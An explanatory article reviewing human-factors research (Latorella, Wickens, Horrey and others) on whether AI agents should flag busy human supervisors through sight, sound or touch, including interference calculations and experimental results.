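# Which Sensory Channels AI Systems Should Use to Interrupt Human Supervisors

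## What happens when a machine interrupts a busy supervisor?

Interruption management is the branch of human factors research on how people notice, judge and fit in new demands while busy with something else. Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits and warships, where people supervise machines that do much of the work. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a person's behalf, have brought the same problem into offices. An agent may work alone for minutes or hours and then need an approval or a missing fact. By then its supervisor, the person responsible for it, has usually turned to other work. Anything the agent raises for the supervisor's attention is a flag, and it has to arrive through a sensory channel: sight, hearing or touch.

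McFarlane and Latorella (2002) pointed out in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* that an agent cannot communicate with its user without first interrupting what the user is doing. Most reasons for interrupting are routine. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* lists reports of progress or difficulty, requests for information or approval, and negotiation over changed goals, and notes that many of these can wait.

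Interviews with current users are consistent with this. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Eleven switch to another work task while an agent runs. One, who tries to notice when a run ends, reported missing it "all the time". In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that people either check the agent's window now and then or rely on a notification, and then have to scroll through logs to work out what has happened. Both samples are small. A missed flag can affect the agent's work as well as delay it. According to *JarvisBench* (2026), which tests how well software coordinates attention between people and agents, an agent that needs human judgment has no guarantee that anyone is watching and often has little choice but to guess and carry on.

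Suppose a supervisor is reviewing a draft contract on screen while discussing it with a colleague on a voice call. One AI agent is paying suppliers, another is compiling a market report, and two more are moving customer records to a new database. The payments agent finds that a supplier's bank details changed overnight, and the bank will send the payment in two minutes. The report agent needs a decision on whether to give prices in dollars or euros. The supervisor is using sight for the contract and hearing for the call, so only touch is mostly free.

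### From the signal to the return

In *Investigating Interruptions*, Latorella (1999) divided the handling of an interruption into stages and used them to plan a flight simulator experiment with fourteen airline pilots. The model separates the ongoing task (here the contract and the call) from the interrupting task (whatever the flag requires).

First, a chime sounds or an icon changes colour. The supervisor notices this signal only if it stands out enough from its surroundings, so the colleague's voice may drown out a chime that would be easy to hear in a quiet room. Noticing the signal draws attention away from the contract, which Latorella calls diversion. The supervisor then has to work out what response the signal requires. This takes up room in working memory, the small store of things a person is holding in mind, which also contains the clause under discussion.

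The supervisor then decides whether to put the contract aside at once, finish the clause first, or leave the flag alone. If the supervisor takes up the flag, the interrupting task is to open the payment, compare the bank details, and stop the transfer. After that, the supervisor has to find the place in the contract and start following the call again.

Resuming a task after an interruption can be harder than it seems. Latorella cites older memory experiments in which people forgot, within about 20 seconds, nearly everything they had not rehearsed, and comparing bank details takes longer than that. The supervisor may return to the right page but forget the objection they were forming a minute earlier. *Attention & Interruption Management for Systems Design* (Spiekermann and Romanow, 2008) describes a far worse case at Detroit, where air traffic control interrupted a crew in the middle of the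 pre-flight checklist. The crew never checked the flaps, and the aircraft crashed.

In Latorella's simulator, procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when a controller's call interrupted them. The calls were routine and the pilots were experienced, so surprise or lack of skill is unlikely to explain the increase. But McFarlane and Latorella describe experiments in which interruptions improved people's performance on simple work, apparently because they concentrated harder, and worsened it on demanding work. Reviewing a contract during a call is demanding work.

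The time spent handling interruptions also adds up. McFarlane and Latorella report that in a 1996 exercise with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, the operators who identified radar contacts received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average. About 90% of the alerts were informational and took 5 to 10 seconds each to review, while the rest called for action and took 30 to 60 seconds. The average alert therefore needed between 7.5 and 15 seconds of work, and at the upper end of that range one person could not have kept up even with nothing else to do.

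Latorella offers the stage model as a useful sequence for analysis and does not claim that it is a validated account of mental processes. Latorella also acknowledges that the model assumes the ongoing task is a familiar procedure, the person recognises the interruption without diagnosis, and interruptions come one at a time. Flags from AI agents will often break the last two assumptions, because an agent's question may be new and four agents can raise flags at the same time. Interpreting an interruption will probably take longer in the office than it did in the simulator.

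### Five outcomes

Latorella distinguishes five ways in which a person may respond to an interruption.

The first is *oblivious dismissal*, in which the person never notices the signal. In the office, the supervisor is reading clause 14 and doesn't notice an icon turn red in the corner of the screen, so the payment goes out. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes a similar lapse before an L-1011 airliner crashed in December 1972. The crew had become absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and failed to notice that someone had accidentally knocked the autopilot off.

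In *unintentional dismissal*, the person notices the signal but misunderstands it. For example, the supervisor hears the payments agent's chime, thinks it means a job has finished, and goes on talking. Poor design can make this more likely. On the Aegis console, the buzzer could sound for one alert while the button for reviewing alerts brought up a different one.

In *intentional dismissal*, the supervisor understands the interruption and chooses not to act on it. For example, the supervisor sees that the report agent is asking about currencies, decides that its default will do, and does nothing. This is sensible if the default is acceptable. Dismissing the payments flag in the same way would be a mistake, but Latorella's label covers both cases. A dismissed flag also tends to stay dismissed, because the supervisor's memory of it fades unless the signal continues or something else brings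 it back to mind.

In *preemptive integration*, the person drops the ongoing task and switches to the interrupting one immediately, without considering whether this is a good moment. A supervisor who breaks off mid-sentence to answer the currency question disrupts the call for no benefit. Training does not reliably prevent this. Airlines generally teach crews to finish a checklist before dealing with a radio call, yet in one simulator study that Latorella reviews, when something interrupted a checklist, crews broke it off 28% of the time. Preemptive integration is not an error in itself, because a fast response is useful when the flag is urgent.

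In the last outcome, *intentional integration*, the supervisor weighs the interruption against the current task, which doesn't happen in the previous outcome. The supervisor sees that the payment goes out in two minutes, asks the colleague to hold on, notes the clause number, and stops the transfer. The currency question can wait until the call ends. Deciding takes additional effort, and people do it imperfectly.

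A supervisor may fail to answer a signal because they missed it, misunderstood it or decided to ignore it. An agent that records only whether and when it got an answer cannot distinguish these cases, though they call for different remedies. A missed signal needs to be more noticeable and a misunderstood one clearer, while an ignored one often needs no change. The choice of channel matters most in the first two cases, because it affects whether the supervisor notices the signal and how easily they understand it.

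### Sight, hearing and touch

The three channels differ in ways that anyone with a phone will recognise.

| | Sight | Hearing | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the eyes turn to it? | Yes for text; a flash or movement can register at the edge of view | No | No |
| Does it persist? | Yes, for as long as it stays on screen | No, unless it repeats or there is a recording | No, unless it repeats |
| How much can it convey? | A great deal, including text, figures and images | Little with a tone, much more with speech | Little: a few patterns or places on the body |
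| Do other people notice it? | Those who can see the screen, or share it | Everyone in earshot, and possibly the other end of a call | Usually only the wearer |
| What masks it? | A busy or moving display; looking elsewhere | Noise, speech and other alerts | Body movement, vibration from vehicles or tools, a loose device |

Claims about sight need the most qualification. Sarter notes that people pick up motion and changes in brightness at the edge of their vision with little or no conscious effort. But the useful field of view can narrow under stress and heavy load, and a moving background of similar colours makes these changes harder to detect. A supervisor might therefore notice a coloured icon beside the contract on a calm afternoon but miss it during a tense negotiation.

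Pilots in Latorella's experiment were slower to begin an interrupting task when it arrived as text than when they heard it. Sarter attributes the delay to the permanence of text, which lets people put a message off. That delay is harmless for the currency question, but it could use up the two minutes for the payment.

*Tactile interruption management* (Hopp-Levine, Smith and colleagues, 2006) observes that people can miss sounds in noisy places and visual cues in visually busy ones, while comparatively few tasks depend on touch. Tasks also tend to interfere with each other less when they use different senses. But a buzz on the wrist cannot convey a specific message, such as that a supplier's bank details have changed.

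Designers have tried to turn comparisons of sensory channels into a procedure. The U.S. Department of Transportation published a tool for in-vehicle displays in which the designer answers five questions on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and each answer carries points for the visual, auditory and tactile channels. The resulting score is a reasonable start, but it applies only to the situation the designer had in mind. In *Advanced Multimodal Solutions for Information Presentation*, a review for NASA, Wenzel and Godfroy-Cooper recommend sound for short commands and alarms. They also report wide agreement that fixed assignments of channels to tasks or types of information are undesirable and perhaps impossible, because users, surroundings and workload change. For example, a chime that suits a supervisor reading alone is a poor choice when the same supervisor is on a call.

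### Alert and message, urgent and routine

An agent can combine channels from the table because a flag has two parts. The alert signals that something needs attention, and the message explains what it is. For example, the agent can use a short vibration for the alert and on-screen text for the message.

Cockpit designers already work this way. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration to aircraft makers, treats the master light and master sound, which get the crew's attention, as separate from the text or voice that identifies the fault. It makes an exception for dangers such as flying towards the ground, where a general alarm followed by a look at a display could take too long. For these, a distinct voice or tone, such as a spoken "pull up", gets the crew's attention and identifies the danger at the same time, accompanied by a visual indication directly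 in front of each pilot.

Separating the alert from the written message helps the supervisor notice a request and return to it later. With an alert, the supervisor doesn't have to remember to look. Hopp-Levine and colleagues describe this as turning a task that depends on keeping track of time into one that depends only on reacting to an event. Alerts would spare the people in Chang and colleagues' study some of their trips back to the agent's window. A written message remains available after the alert ends. Latorella recommends giving cockpit crews a way to replay any spoken request or read it as text. A supervisor who half-hears an agent's question during a call also needs a way to check it.

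The other distinction is between urgent flags, which lose most of their value if the supervisor does not act within seconds or minutes, and routine flags, which lose little by waiting for the next pause. Urgency is different from importance. Choosing how to merge duplicate customer records may matter far more to the company than one supplier's payment, but the question is routine if the database agents can work on other records until the evening.

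The US rule on cockpit alerts, as given in FAA (2022), sorts them into three grades by how soon the crew must notice and respond. A warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately and respond later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. Under the FAA guidance, one sense is normally enough for an advisory, and the recommended place for it is one that the crew scans periodically. Cautions are also useful in an office, where a supervisor on a call may need to know now that the payments agent will need a decision in ten minutes, so they can end the call in time.

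*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same policy for AI agents. Questions that can wait should stay quietly accessible, and time-sensitive decisions should get stronger signals. The paper is a design proposal with a prototype, and it leaves open what to do when several agents make requests at the same time. Grouping the requests reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent request.

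Grading flags by urgency is also harder for an agent than for an aircraft maker. Engineers can decide in advance how urgent an engine fire is, but an agent that finds changed bank details has to estimate for itself how much harm a delay would do. If it gets that wrong, choosing a good channel will not make up for the error.

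## Why do two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense?

Interference is the loss of performance when a person does two tasks together instead of separately. Part of it depends only on how hard the tasks are. In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a single pool of mental effort that all tasks draw on, so that performance suffers when the tasks together need more effort than is available. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why drivers tend to cope better with directions they hear than with directions they read. Kahneman acknowledged that some interference seemed to come from the mental structures two tasks share rather than the effort they take.

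The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple resource theory to explain this interference. In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens recalls that the theory grew out of a comparison of more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. Tasks that used different mental processes were easier to combine, and making one harder sometimes did not worsen performance on the other. A single pool of mental resources cannot easily explain that result, because extra effort on one task would leave less for the other. Wickens proposed that people have several pools, each with its own limit.

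Wickens wanted every division between resources to match both a known division in the brain and a choice a designer can make, such as between text and speech. Three divisions met both tests, and Wickens later added another within vision.

### The four dimensions

The *stage of processing* separates perceiving and thinking from acting. Someone can follow the news on the radio while peeling potatoes, but has more trouble following it while trying to remember a list of errands, because understanding speech and holding words in mind draw on the same resources.

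The *code* separates words and other symbols from space and movement. Most drivers can talk while steering into a parking space, but few people can talk while writing an email about something else.

The *sense* distinction, between sight and hearing, applies only to perception. A cook watching a pan can follow a recipe more easily if someone reads it aloud.

The last dimension divides sight into *focal* and *ambient* vision. Focal vision picks out fine detail, mostly at the centre of gaze, and people need it for reading. Ambient vision covers the whole field of view and registers movement and orientation. A pedestrian can read a shop sign while walking in a straight line because ambient vision is enough to guide walking.

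Using different senses for two tasks reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. A seen task and a heard task still compete for general perceptual resources. If both involve language, as when an agent speaks while its supervisor reads a contract, they also compete for verbal resources. The choice of sense matters most when the supervisor is overloaded. Wickens notes that the theory adds little when a person has capacity to spare.

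### Calculating interference

Horrey and Wickens's *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness* (2003) gives a way to estimate how much two tasks will interfere. In their example, a driver has to read back a phone number that either appears on a display or comes through the car's speakers.

The calculation starts with a *demand vector* for each task, a row of scores for how much the task needs each of eight resources. These are focal and ambient vision, spatial and verbal hearing, spatial and verbal thought, and spatial and verbal response. Spatial responses are usually hand movements and verbal ones are speech. A score of 0 means the task does not use the resource, 1 means it uses some, and higher scores mean it uses more.

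City driving scores 2 for focal vision, 1 for ambient vision, 2 for spatial thought and 1 for spatial response. Reading aloud a number shown just below the driver's line of sight scores 1 each for focal vision, verbal thought and speech. Repeating a spoken number scores 2 each for verbal hearing, verbal thought and speech.

Adding up a vector gives the *demand total*, which is 6 for city driving, 3 for the displayed number and 6 for the spoken one. The combined demand is therefore 9 with the display and 12 with speech. Horrey and Wickens don't explain why the spoken number scores twice as high as the displayed one. A likely reason is that the driver can't hear the spoken digits again, so has to remember them all.

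The *conflict matrix* is a grid with a value for every pair of resources, from 0 if two tasks can share them perfectly to 1 if they cannot share them at all. In *Attention Drivers!*, a thesis on driver distraction, van Engelen (2011) explains the rule behind most of the values. Every pair starts at 0.2, for the basic interference between any two tasks done at once, and gains 0.2 for each dimension on which the resources match. Two tasks that both need focal vision match on stage, sense and code, so they score 0.8. Focal vision and verbal hearing match only on stage, so they score 0.4. Thought doesn't belong to any one sense, so its values are averages. Experts also adjust some values by hand. For example, two spoken replies score 1, because nobody can say two things at once.

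To find the conflict between two tasks, the designer pairs each resource that one task uses with each resource that the other uses, and adds up the values. These are the values for city driving:

| Resource used by the phone-number task | Focal vision | Ambient vision | Spatial thought | Spatial response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal vision (displayed number only) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
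| Verbal hearing (spoken number only) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Verbal thought (both versions) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Speech (both versions) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The spoken number conflicts less with driving (1.7 + 2.2 + 1.6 = 5.5) than the displayed number does (2.5 + 2.2 + 1.6 = 6.3), but its demand is higher.

Total interference is the sum of demand and conflict. Because the two are on different scales, Horrey and Wickens first rescale each across the study's nine combinations of three kinds of road and three ways of presenting the number. Adding the raw numbers instead would give 15.3 for the display and 17.5 for speech, which would make speech look worse. Combined demand ranged from 7 to 12, while conflict took only two values, 6.3 for both displays and 5.5 for speech.

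If the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the displayed number scores 0.4 for demand and 1 for conflict, a total of 1.4. The spoken number scores 1 for demand and 0 for conflict, a total of 1.0, so speech now looks better.

This result depends heavily on which combinations are in the set. The two conflict values differ by only 0.8, but that difference spans the whole scale because the set contains no other values. In a set with a wider range of conflict, the same difference would count for less, and the extra demand of listening could outweigh it. Moving a message from sight to hearing can therefore reduce conflict without reducing total interference.

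By the same arithmetic, the better channel depends on what the supervisor is doing. Suppose reviewing a contract uses focal vision and verbal thought, and answering a flag takes verbal thought and a mouse click. A written flag then has a conflict score of 3.4 with the review, and a spoken flag has a score of 3.2. If the supervisor is also on a call, which adds verbal hearing and speech, the scores rise to 6.1 for the written flag and 6.5 for the spoken one, so the written flag now conflicts less. The differences are small, and the scores are only illustrative.

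### How well the predictions fit

Horrey and Wickens compared their scores with results from 25 drivers in a simulator. The drivers read back numbers of 4, 7 or 10 digits. They either heard each number or saw it on one of two displays. One display was 7 degrees below the horizon and the other was 38 degrees away, near the middle of the dashboard. The drivers were told to prioritize controlling the car and avoiding hazards.

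The model explained 85% of the variation in how much driving delayed responses to the numbers. Wickens later reported 92% and mentioned a slightly modified formula. The model also explained 98% of the variation in how much the numbers delayed responses to hazards on the road. But hazards were rare, so this figure comes from only three averages, one for each way of presenting the number. A straight line often passes close to three points, so 98% is weaker evidence than it sounds.

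For lane keeping, the figure was only 2%. Horrey and Wickens conclude that the drivers protected this part of the task, so the interference affected the phone numbers and noticing hazards instead. Wickens later gave another reason. Drivers can use ambient vision to hold the lane while glancing down, and the model did not treat ambient vision as a fully separate channel.

If people protect the most visible part of their work, an interruption can look harmless when it isn't. A supervisor who receives a flag during a call may keep the conversation going smoothly but miss a bad clause in the contract. Someone who judged the flag's effect by the conversation alone would overlook that mistake.

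The simulator study has two other weaknesses as a test. Horrey and Wickens had reported the results a year earlier, so they were fitting the model to known data. They also did not show that the model needed the conflict matrix, since demand alone might have predicted much of the same pattern.

*A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR* (El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) addressed the second weakness. In the study, 39 people did a visual tracking task and a digit task in virtual reality, and the researchers built up the model one part at a time. Adding conflict to the model gave a better fit than demand alone, and adding a penalty for the visual angle between the two tasks improved the fit further. Performance fell more on the digit task than on the tracking task, which again suggests that people protect the task they put first.

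The penalty for distance fills a gap in the 2003 calculation, which assigns the same conflict with driving to a number near the line of sight and a number on the dashboard. That calculation counts the distance only as one extra point of demand. Distance matters in an office too, because a message beside the contract and a message on a second monitor both use focal vision, but only the second monitor makes the supervisor look away.

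### Limits of the calculation

Experts have to choose the demand scores and conflict values, and their choices affect the answer. For example, Horrey and Wickens describe ambient vision as essentially spatial, but their 2003 matrix gives it more conflict with verbal thought (0.7) than with spatial thought (0.5). Focal vision, which handles letters and digits, has the opposite pattern. Swapping the two sets of values would halve the advantage of speech, because the displayed number's conflict would fall from 6.3 to 5.9 while the spoken number's stayed at 5.5. The rescaled totals for these nine combinations would not change, because conflict would still take only two values.

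The scores are also relative. A designer can use them to estimate which of two ways of presenting a message will interfere more, but not whether either is acceptable. The scores also don't show which task will suffer. That depends on how people divide their attention, which Wickens notes several things can disrupt, including auditory preemption, the tendency of a sound to pull attention away from a visual task.

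Some interference comes from the content of the tasks. Wickens gives the example of two tasks that both involve digits, which people can confuse even when the tasks use different resources. A supervisor checking prices in a contract could confuse them with an account number that an agent reads aloud.

Interference also depends on what makes a task difficult. In *Multitasking Tug-of-War* (2025), El Iskandarani, Bolton and Riggs combined visual tracking with a task in which people detected targets by eye or by ear. Presenting the items faster made tracking interfere more with detection, whether people were looking or listening. Making the targets harder to tell from the other items increased the interference only in the visual version. Sending messages by sound may therefore help a supervisor who has to make fine visual distinctions, but it may not help one who is getting too many messages.

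### Separate resources or one pair of eyes?

A simpler explanation for much of this evidence is that people can look at only one place at a time, so two visual tasks force them to move their eyes back and forth, while a visual task and an auditory one do not. Ho, Nikolic and Sarter, in *Multimodal Information Presentation in Support of Timesharing and Effective Interruption Management* (2001), note that researchers still disagreed about whether the senses have separate central resources or whether using two senses just reduces these eye movements. They argue that designers can benefit from the effect either way.

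Their own experiment shows the effect but does not establish its cause. Thirty-two students directed simulated air traffic on a screen and sometimes had to count fast pulses, which were flashing circles, beeps or vibrations on the wrists. The students did about 37% of the heard and felt counts while directing traffic, but only 16% of the visual ones. When a count could wait, they delayed the visual ones by 22 seconds on average and the others by about 15. They also made more mistakes on visual counts when directing traffic at the same time, although the three kinds were equally easy on their own.

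The students seem to have recognised the clash and scheduled their work around it. An interruption that uses the same sense as the ongoing task may therefore cause delays instead of errors. The alert in this experiment was always a red box on the screen, so the results apply to the channel of the interrupting task, not that of the alert.

Brill (2007) matched the tasks more carefully in *A Comparison Of Attentional Reserve Capacity Across Three Sensory Modalities*. People counted white boxes, tones or vibrations from a belt around the waist. With no other task, they were 88% to 90% correct in all three channels at moderate difficulty. In a second experiment, 31 of them counted while watching four gauges and pressing a key whenever one went out of range. Accuracy fell to 68% for the boxes, 77% for the tones and 80% for the vibrations. The difference between tones and vibrations was too small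 to be reliable.

Scores fell by about 21 points on the visual count and about half as much, 10 points, on the heard and felt counts. That remaining loss fits the theory's assumption that any two tasks share some resources. But the boxes appeared on a separate screen above the gauges, so eye movements may explain part of the drop in the visual count. Brill also could not rule out a single pool of resources, because the heard and felt counts might have drawn equal amounts from it.

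The participants in that experiment kept up their performance on the gauges. Brill, Mouloua and Hendricks (2009) used a similar arrangement in *Compensatory strategies for managing the workload demands*, but their participants let performance on the main task decline despite instructions not to. Their visual monitoring was worst when the added task was also visual. Sharing a sense can therefore hurt performance on either task, depending on which one people protect.

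Some of the remaining interference probably comes from making decisions. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed experiments in which people had to respond to two signals in quick succession, and found evidence of a persistent bottleneck in choosing actions and probably in retrieving memories. Using a different sense for the second task would not remove this bottleneck. The payments agent can alert the supervisor by sight, sound or touch, but the supervisor still has to decide whether to stop the transfer, and probably can't do that while also deciding how to answer the colleague.

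### Does touch have its own resource?

The matrix that Horrey and Wickens used has no row for touch, and Wickens still listed touch as a missing part of the theory in 2008. This is a serious gap for anyone designing alerts, because touch is often the only sense a supervisor has free during a call.

Van Engelen tried to fill this gap after corresponding with Wickens, who expected touch to behave much like hearing. Van Engelen added spatial touch (such as feeling the distance between buttons) and verbal touch (such as reading braille) to the matrix, using the same rule to set their values.

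If a buzz on the wrist counts as spatial touch and requires no response, these values give it a conflict score of 1.47 with reading a contract during a call. A chime and an icon on the screen each score 1.67. The difference is the 0.2 that the rule adds for a shared sense, so it follows directly from the assumption that touch is separate. Van Engelen did not test the extended matrix against measured performance.

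The experiments by Ho and Brill support treating touch as separate from sight. They provide much less evidence about whether touch is separate from hearing, because the ongoing task was always visual. A stronger test would also include ongoing tasks that people hear or feel.

For *Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task Performance* (2018), Bovard, Sprehn and colleagues ran such a test with 31 people who watched a video filmed from a driver's seat. The ongoing task was to pick out numbers on road signs, listen for numbers in spoken directions, or count buzzes on the left wrist. The interruption was a number changing colour in the corner of the screen, a beep, or a buzz on the right wrist, and people pressed a key when they noticed it. The table gives their average response times in seconds.

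| Ongoing task | Colour change | Beep | Buzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading road signs | 1.53 | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| Listening to directions | 1.31 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| Counting buzzes | 1.57 | 1.44 | 1.15 |

The results for sight and hearing fit the theory. People reading signs responded faster to the beep than to the colour change, and people listening to directions responded faster to the colour change. The results for touch don't fit, because people responded to the buzz fastest when they were already counting buzzes, which is when the theory would predict the most interference.

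Bovard and colleagues suggest that the buzz may have been too simple to cause a conflict, since people only had to notice it, not count it. People who were counting buzzes may also have been readier to notice another one. Bovard and colleagues cite earlier work by Scerra and Brill that found the opposite, with people performing significantly worse when both tasks used touch. The evidence that two touch tasks interfere with each other is therefore mixed, and the interference may depend on how much information the vibrations carry.

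Response times also leave out the interruptions people never noticed. Across the three ongoing tasks, people missed 42 colour changes and none of the beeps or buzzes. People reading signs responded about a tenth of a second more slowly to the buzz than to the colour change, but a delay that short would usually matter far less than a missed alert.

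## When does a sound help the alert but harm the task in hand?

A sound that nobody misses, such as the beep in Bovard and colleagues' experiment, may also be hard to ignore, which could harm the task the person was already doing.

Suppose a supervisor is watching a live chart of outgoing payments when an agent raises a flag. Multiple resource theory predicts that a spoken flag will disturb the watching less than a written one, because hearing and sight draw on partly separate resources. Auditory preemption, in which a sound pulls attention away from the ongoing task, would make the spoken flag more disruptive, even if the supervisor's eyes stay on the chart. The supervisor could respond quickly to the spoken flag under either account, so an experiment has to measure performance on the ongoing task to distinguish them.

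### Capturing attention and keeping it

A sound could preempt a visual task in two ways. In *onset preemption*, the start of the sound captures attention, which is why designers use sounds for alarms. In *strategic preemption*, the person chooses to keep their attention on a spoken message because they may forget part of it if they return to their work too soon. Text gives them less reason to delay their return, since they can reread it.

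The remedy depends on how the sound harms the task. If the start of the sound disrupts the task, a short message will disrupt it about as much as a long one, so the designer should change the sound or use it less often. If people neglect the task to remember the message, a shorter message or a written copy should help.

Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt (2005), in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources*, tested these predictions with 36 students. Their ongoing task, a simplified form of steering, was to keep a drifting cursor on target with a joystick. At unpredictable moments, about every 10 seconds, they received a phone number of 4, 7 or 10 digits and had to say it aloud, as if dialling by voice. They either heard the number or saw it on a display, whose position varied from directly over the tracking task to 45 degrees away. They were told to give both tasks equal priority.

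The experiment mainly compared a spoken number with one displayed 7.5 degrees from the tracking task. People began their reply after 0.62 seconds when they heard the number and 0.90 seconds when they saw it. But they tracked worse with sound. They moved the joystick more just after the number arrived, and their tracking error was 10% larger while they spoke. The results were similar when the number appeared on top of the tracking task, so eye movements don't explain why people responded more slowly to displayed numbers.

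With a nearby display, sound helped the interrupting task and harmed the ongoing one, as auditory preemption predicts. When the display was farther away, at 15 degrees, people did better on both tasks with the spoken number than with the displayed one, as multiple resource theory predicts.

For someone sitting 60 centimetres from a screen, 15 degrees is about 16 centimetres. The corner of a 27-inch monitor is about 30 degrees from its centre, and the centre of a second monitor beside it is about 45 degrees away. If the results carry over to office work, a notification in the corner of a large screen is far enough away for sound to be better for both tasks.

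Each extra degree of separation between the displays added 2.5 units of tracking error between 15 and 32 degrees, and 5 units beyond that, where people had to turn their heads as well as their eyes. Across the whole range, tracking error rose by 70%, while performance on the phone numbers worsened by 30%. Distance therefore harmed the ongoing task more, even though people were told to treat the two tasks equally. Wickens and colleagues advise keeping displays within 25 to 30 degrees of each other.

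### Why the length of the message matters

Spoken numbers did less harm to the tracking task as they got longer, even though ten digits are much harder to remember than four. If people had neglected tracking to hold on to the number, longer numbers should have done more harm. Wickens and colleagues conclude that attention shifted abruptly when the sound started, and that people were not deliberately staying with the message.

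This is reasonable evidence against strategic preemption in that experiment, but it has gaps. The extra tracking error appeared while people were speaking, and a shift of attention at the start of the sound doesn't fully explain why it lasted that long. The paper reports response times for the phone numbers but not how many digits people got right, so they may have protected their tracking by giving up on some of the longer numbers.

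The result also doesn't show that long spoken messages are harmless. A phone number needs no interpretation, and the students could forget it as soon as they had repeated it. A supervisor who hears that a supplier's bank details have changed has to remember the message while opening the payment and comparing the account numbers, so they have more reason to keep rehearsing it than the students did.

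The experiment also doesn't settle whether sound has any advantage beyond reducing eye movements. Wickens and colleagues say it is "somewhat of an enigma" which conditions still favor sound when it doesn't reduce them.

### Interrupting someone who is already listening

The students' ongoing task was visual, so their results are weak evidence about a supervisor on a call. The simulator experiment with fourteen airline pilots in *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance* (Latorella, 1998) is better evidence because it compared interruptions to an auditory task with interruptions to a visual one.

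The listening task was a 45-second recording about conditions at the airport, from which the pilots had to note three items. The visual task was to find on a status page which equipment was not working. During one of these tasks, air traffic control told the pilots to enter a new approach into the flight computer, either by voice or as text. The text began with a brief sound so that both kinds of instruction would get attention equally well. Any difference between them should then come mainly from the message, not from the alert.

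The table gives the average results for each combination. The first error column covers the procedure that the instruction interrupted, and the second covers the instruction.

| Ongoing task | Instruction | Errors in the procedure | Errors in carrying out the instruction | Seconds from acknowledging it to starting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to a recording | Voice | 0.96 | 0.14 | 12.0 |
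| Listening to a recording | Text | 0.29 | 0.25 | 23.7 |
| Reading a status page | Voice | 0.39 | 0.43 | 10.2 |
| Reading a status page | Text | 0.21 | 0.11 | 11.0 |

Pilots made by far the most procedural errors when a voice interrupted the spoken recording they were listening to. Only this combination differed reliably from the other three on that measure. Two voices at once are hard to follow, and a listener, unlike a reader, has no place on a page to return to afterwards. A supervisor faces the same problems if an agent speaks during a call.

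Text avoided most of those errors. The delay in starting on it occurred almost entirely when pilots were listening to a recording, when they took about twice as long to begin as in any other condition. They may have been waiting for the recording to finish, which would have been sensible because the instruction stayed on the screen. For the supervisor with a payment going out in two minutes, a 24-second delay is acceptable if it prevents a mistake on the call, but it would be too long for an alert that needed a response within ten seconds.

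Multiple resource theory fits the other results in the table less well. Pilots made the fewest errors of both kinds when text interrupted a visual task, even though both used sight. They made the most errors in carrying out the instruction when a voice interrupted a visual task. This may be because the pilots mostly switched between the tasks instead of doing them together. Text that stays visible makes switching easier, because people can finish a step, read the instruction and then find their place again. Spoken instructions also added about 7 seconds to the total time for the procedure and the interruption.

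The samples are small, with 28 observations in most cells of the table, and Latorella accepted results as significant at the 0.10 level instead of the usual 0.05. The finding about one voice interrupting another is easily significant at the 0.05 level, but the general tendency for text to delay the start of the task is not.

### Simple tones and the case against preemption

An alert may be just a chime, which is simpler than a phone number or an air traffic instruction, and the evidence for chimes is more encouraging. In *Simple Auditory and Visual Interruptions of a Continuous Visual Tracking Task*, Nees and Sampsell (2021) had 62 people follow a moving target on a screen while responding to simple tones or icons, each of which required a quick choice between responses.

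Nees and Sampsell found that the icons disrupted tracking more than the tones did, with no sign of auditory preemption. People reported the lowest workload with tones, as long as there was no background noise. An interruption affected tracking for about 1.5 seconds, which the researchers treat as a minimum because their alerts were as simple as possible.

Losing a second and a half once an hour matters little, but operators in the Aegis exercise faced an alert every 11.5 seconds. At that rate, the loss would affect about 13% of their time, not counting the time spent reading messages.

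This experiment and the one with phone numbers may disagree for several reasons. The students with phone numbers had to take in a string of digits and speak it, while the people who heard tones only had to tell one from another. Planning speech takes effort and could itself disturb tracking. A sudden loud sound can also startle people, which would interrupt their movements whether or not hearing has any special effect on attention. An effect of 10% could be partly due to chance, particularly if it appears in some laboratories and not in others. It is therefore uncertain whether auditory preemption is a general property of sound or a result of particular sounds and tasks.

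Other research suggests that what people must do with a sound matters more than its presence. Röer, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Don't talk to me! Relevant sound disrupts visual search*, ran three experiments in which people searched for a target on a screen. Sounds disrupted the search when people had to attend to them, but not when they could ignore them. A chime from an agent falls between these cases, because the supervisor has to notice it but may not have to do much with it.

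An unexpected alert can also disrupt the task, whether it is heard or felt. In *Cross-Modal Distraction by Deviance*, unexpected vibrations disrupted a visual task, as unexpected sounds did. A buzz on the wrist may therefore also capture attention at its onset, but unlike a chime during a call, it doesn't mask what the colleague is saying.

Speech can interfere with reading even when the reader is trying to ignore the speech. Zhang and Li (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the irrelevant speech effect in complex language processing tasks*, combined 117 results from 30 studies and found an average effect of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.27. The harm remained significant but small in the 113 results left after they excluded outliers.

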